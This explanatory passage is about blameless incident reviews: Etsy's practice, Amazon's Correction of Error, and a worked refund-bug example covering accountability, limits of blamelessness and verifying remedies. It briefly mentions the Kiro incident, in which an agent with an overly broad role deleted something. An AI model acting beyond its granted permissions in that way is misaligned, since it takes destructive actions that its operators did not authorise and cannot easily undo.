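Many software companies examine failures in a blameless review, a meeting and written report that aim to explain a failure without punishing people for honest mistakes. In a 2012 essay supporting these reviews, John Allspaw, then at the online marketplace Etsy, argued that engineers who expect punishment will hide the details that would prevent the next failure. Engineers at Etsy described what they had done, expected and assumed, without fear of punishment.

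Amazon has a similar practice called Correction of Error, which it says it has used for more than two decades. Its teams review incidents together whether or not customers noticed them. Amazon reviewed the Kiro incident this way even though it says the effect was small. Reviewing minor failures is sensible because the same overly broad role could have deleted something far more important.

Suppose Chloe had approved the original double-refund fix, and the shop had refused 300 customers a refund for their second return. If she expects to lose her bonus, her safest answer is that she read the change carefully. The team would then conclude that she doesn't understand refunds and send her on a course. If she can safely admit that she had ten minutes, saw a passing test and never thought about separate returns, the team learns that it needs a better test and a smaller queue.

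Chloe is still accountable in Bovens's sense, because she has to explain herself and the review can have consequences, such as taking refund changes away from her until she has had more training. Dan, who submitted the change, has to explain it too. The team gives every remedy an owner and a deadline. Dan has until Friday to add a test with two returns from one order, and Amina will limit the number of open high-tier changes from Monday.

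Blamelessness should not extend to a person who knowingly turns off the code-owner rule to meet a deadline or invents the evidence in a verification record, because neither is an honest mistake. The team should agree in advance that such cases go to a manager or the personnel department. Before referring anyone, it should ask whether bypassing the rule was common, because punishing one person for a common practice would not end it.

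A review that avoids blaming engineers can also shield managers from justified criticism. It may recommend a new test but never mention that the company had doubled its agents without adding a verifier. The payments team can reduce this risk by recording the workload on the day of the approval and asking somebody from outside Amina's line of management to lead the review. It should also keep every draft of the report. If somebody deletes a suspected cause, as the Financial Times says happened at Amazon, readers can see the deletion and ask why.

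Finally, the team has to check that the remedies work. A month after the review, Hugo can submit the original double-refund fix again in the separate copy of the codebase. If the new test doesn't stop it, the team should reopen the review.
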